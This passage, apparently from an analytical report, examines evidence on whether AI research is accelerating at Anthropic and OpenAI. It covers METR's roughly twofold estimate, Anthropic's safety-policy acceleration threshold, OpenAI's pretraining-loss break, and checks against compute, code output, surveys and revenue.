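The same problems affect the most closely watched estimate of 2026. From August to October, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff and AI use. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

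| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same range and the same figure for all developers. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

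The range across analyses is wider than the confidence interval, mainly at the lower end, and it reflects how much the result depends on the method, whereas the interval covers noise within one method. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The earlier figures for Anthropic may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

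A change in who leads could also make a trend that combines developers appear to accelerate. Suppose developer A starts at 100 and gains 10 points a year, while developer B starts at 85 and gains 20. B takes the lead after 18 months, and the best score then rises twice as fast, though neither developer has sped up. If each developer improves at a constant rate, a change of leader can only make the combined trend steeper. We should therefore fit a separate trend to each developer before saying that the whole field has accelerated.

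A single jump could explain part of Anthropic's result. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend (section 8) and came out halfway through METR's later period. By the formula above, a lasting jump of that size would raise the slope fitted over a year from 13.6 points to about 22, or 1.6 times the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

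dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. Starting the faster trend ten weeks later, to allow time for the new model to help with research, gave 1.69. Leaving out the Mythos models gave a steeper recent slope, about 35 points a year instead of 27 to 29, but dprkay suspects that the smaller models were catching up by learning from Mythos. These are informal fits to a handful of points. They still suggest that both a jump and a faster pace are likely, with a smaller acceleration than 1.9.

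The cause of an acceleration is harder to establish than the pace. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

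nostalgebraist proposes a simpler cause. OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold, once, and Anthropic's change may be the same large-scale training for reasoning arriving a year later. If AI assistance had added a second doubling to the first, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Popst, in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, adds that the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. Popst suspects a temporary boost from expensive methods that developers are scaling up from a low starting point. In that case, progress should slow as those methods reach the limits of available computing. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve.

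### A threshold at twice the old pace

Anthropic's safety policy makes the size of the acceleration consequential. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions of its threshold for dramatic acceleration:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

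METR's interval for the ratio, 1.5 to 2.8, includes 2. If we treat it as a rough bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true ratio has a 37% chance of exceeding 2 when we centre the curve on 1.9, and a 56% chance when we centre it on the middle of the interval. Neither figure accounts for uncertainty from the choice of method or benchmarks.

The ratio depends on the old pace as much as the new one. With a new pace of 29 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 implies an old pace of about 15.3, while an old pace of 14.5 would make the ratio exactly 2. A difference of less than one point a year in a trend that ended in 2025 can therefore determine whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

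This problem had already come up in August. Anthropic's public risk report said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed low catastrophic risks, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

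Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded in early November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in an amended stock-market filing on 10 November, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress more than what it had observed from current models. The words "or expects" allow this, which is useful because a company that waited for a statistically clear doubling could spend a year above the threshold before recognising it.

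A strict threshold of 2 gives companies and critics a reason to argue over the second decimal place. It would be better to publish the interval, the baseline and the results of alternative analyses, and to increase precautions gradually as the estimate approaches 2.

### OpenAI's sevenfold change

Later in November, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reported a much larger number. It analysed 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured their pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training) on a fixed set of its own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

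The two figures come from different companies and measure different things, and a ratio of slopes depends on the scale, so they don't show that OpenAI has accelerated almost four times as much as Anthropic. Some loss always remains, because no model can predict text perfectly. Suppose the part that better models could remove was 0.30 in early 2022. Four years at the old rate would reduce it to 0.212, and one more year at the new rate would reduce it to 0.056. Measured on the logarithm of the removable loss, the pace would have risen about 15-fold. If the removable part had started at 1.0, the same rates would give an eightfold rise.

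Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A chart of loss would not show that 22-point gain, much of which came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about loss and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve for comparison. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool because it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

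Conversely, loss can apparently change pace while capability scores don't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss breaks its earlier trend, but the ECI and METR's capability index, the MCI, do not. To explain this, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. The hypothesis comes from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports.

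gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation for the break in loss. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. It then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and made use of computing power that had built up in the meantime. Two years of progress at the old rate would lower the loss by only 0.044, which takes less than four months at the new rate. The explanation therefore works only if the failed attempts had held the old rate well below normal. It predicts that the fall will slow once OpenAI has caught up, so the next few models should be a good test.

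### Checks outside the benchmarks

If capability is rising faster, something in its production should have changed. Computing power is the easiest input to check. The *Rosetta Stone* researchers modelled ability as

C = k ln F + b

where F is the amount of computing used in training and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 and found that better algorithms added about 0.30 units a year. Total progress was 0.55 units a year, so the remaining 0.25 fits growth in computing of about 4.5-fold a year. To double total progress with the same algorithms, computing would have to grow about 120-fold a year, which would be hard to hide. The estimate of k is rough, because it comes from three families of Llama models, but the conclusion agrees with METR's. Lorica reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration.

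That leaves better algorithms, and the people and AI systems that develop them. Cotra estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of progress. If computing grows as before, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. In a simple model where labour and computing for experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would need a four- to ninefold boost. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12-fold.

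Such reports need checking against output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But if coding takes a share c of researchers' time and AI makes it k times as fast, the whole job speeds up only by

1 / (1 - c + c/k)

If researchers spend half their time coding, making coding eight times faster speeds up their work 1.8-fold, and even instant coding could only double it. Kwa, a METR researcher, also argues that code output overstates research progress, though others at METR disagree with the analysis. When code is easy to produce, a team can test many more ideas without finding good ones more often. For research to go ten times faster, AI would have to speed up almost everything researchers do, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

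Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) gave lower figures, estimating that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overrate AI's effect on their productivity. The survey included people outside Anthropic, so its results don't directly contradict the figures from Anthropic's staff.

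A randomised experiment would be better evidence, but AI's popularity has made one difficult to run. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 20% in early 2025, and started a larger study that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer trusts the larger study's results. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do some tasks without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. Lower pay also changed who took part, and developers who ran several AI agents at once could not reliably record the time each task took.

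Task lengths inside companies are another useful check. Naam found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew slowly (section 7), which suggests that some recent gains on well-specified tasks have not carried over to ordinary research work.

Revenue measures capability less directly, but benchmark designers can't affect it. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with 10% and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the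 third, even though neither company's growth rate changes.
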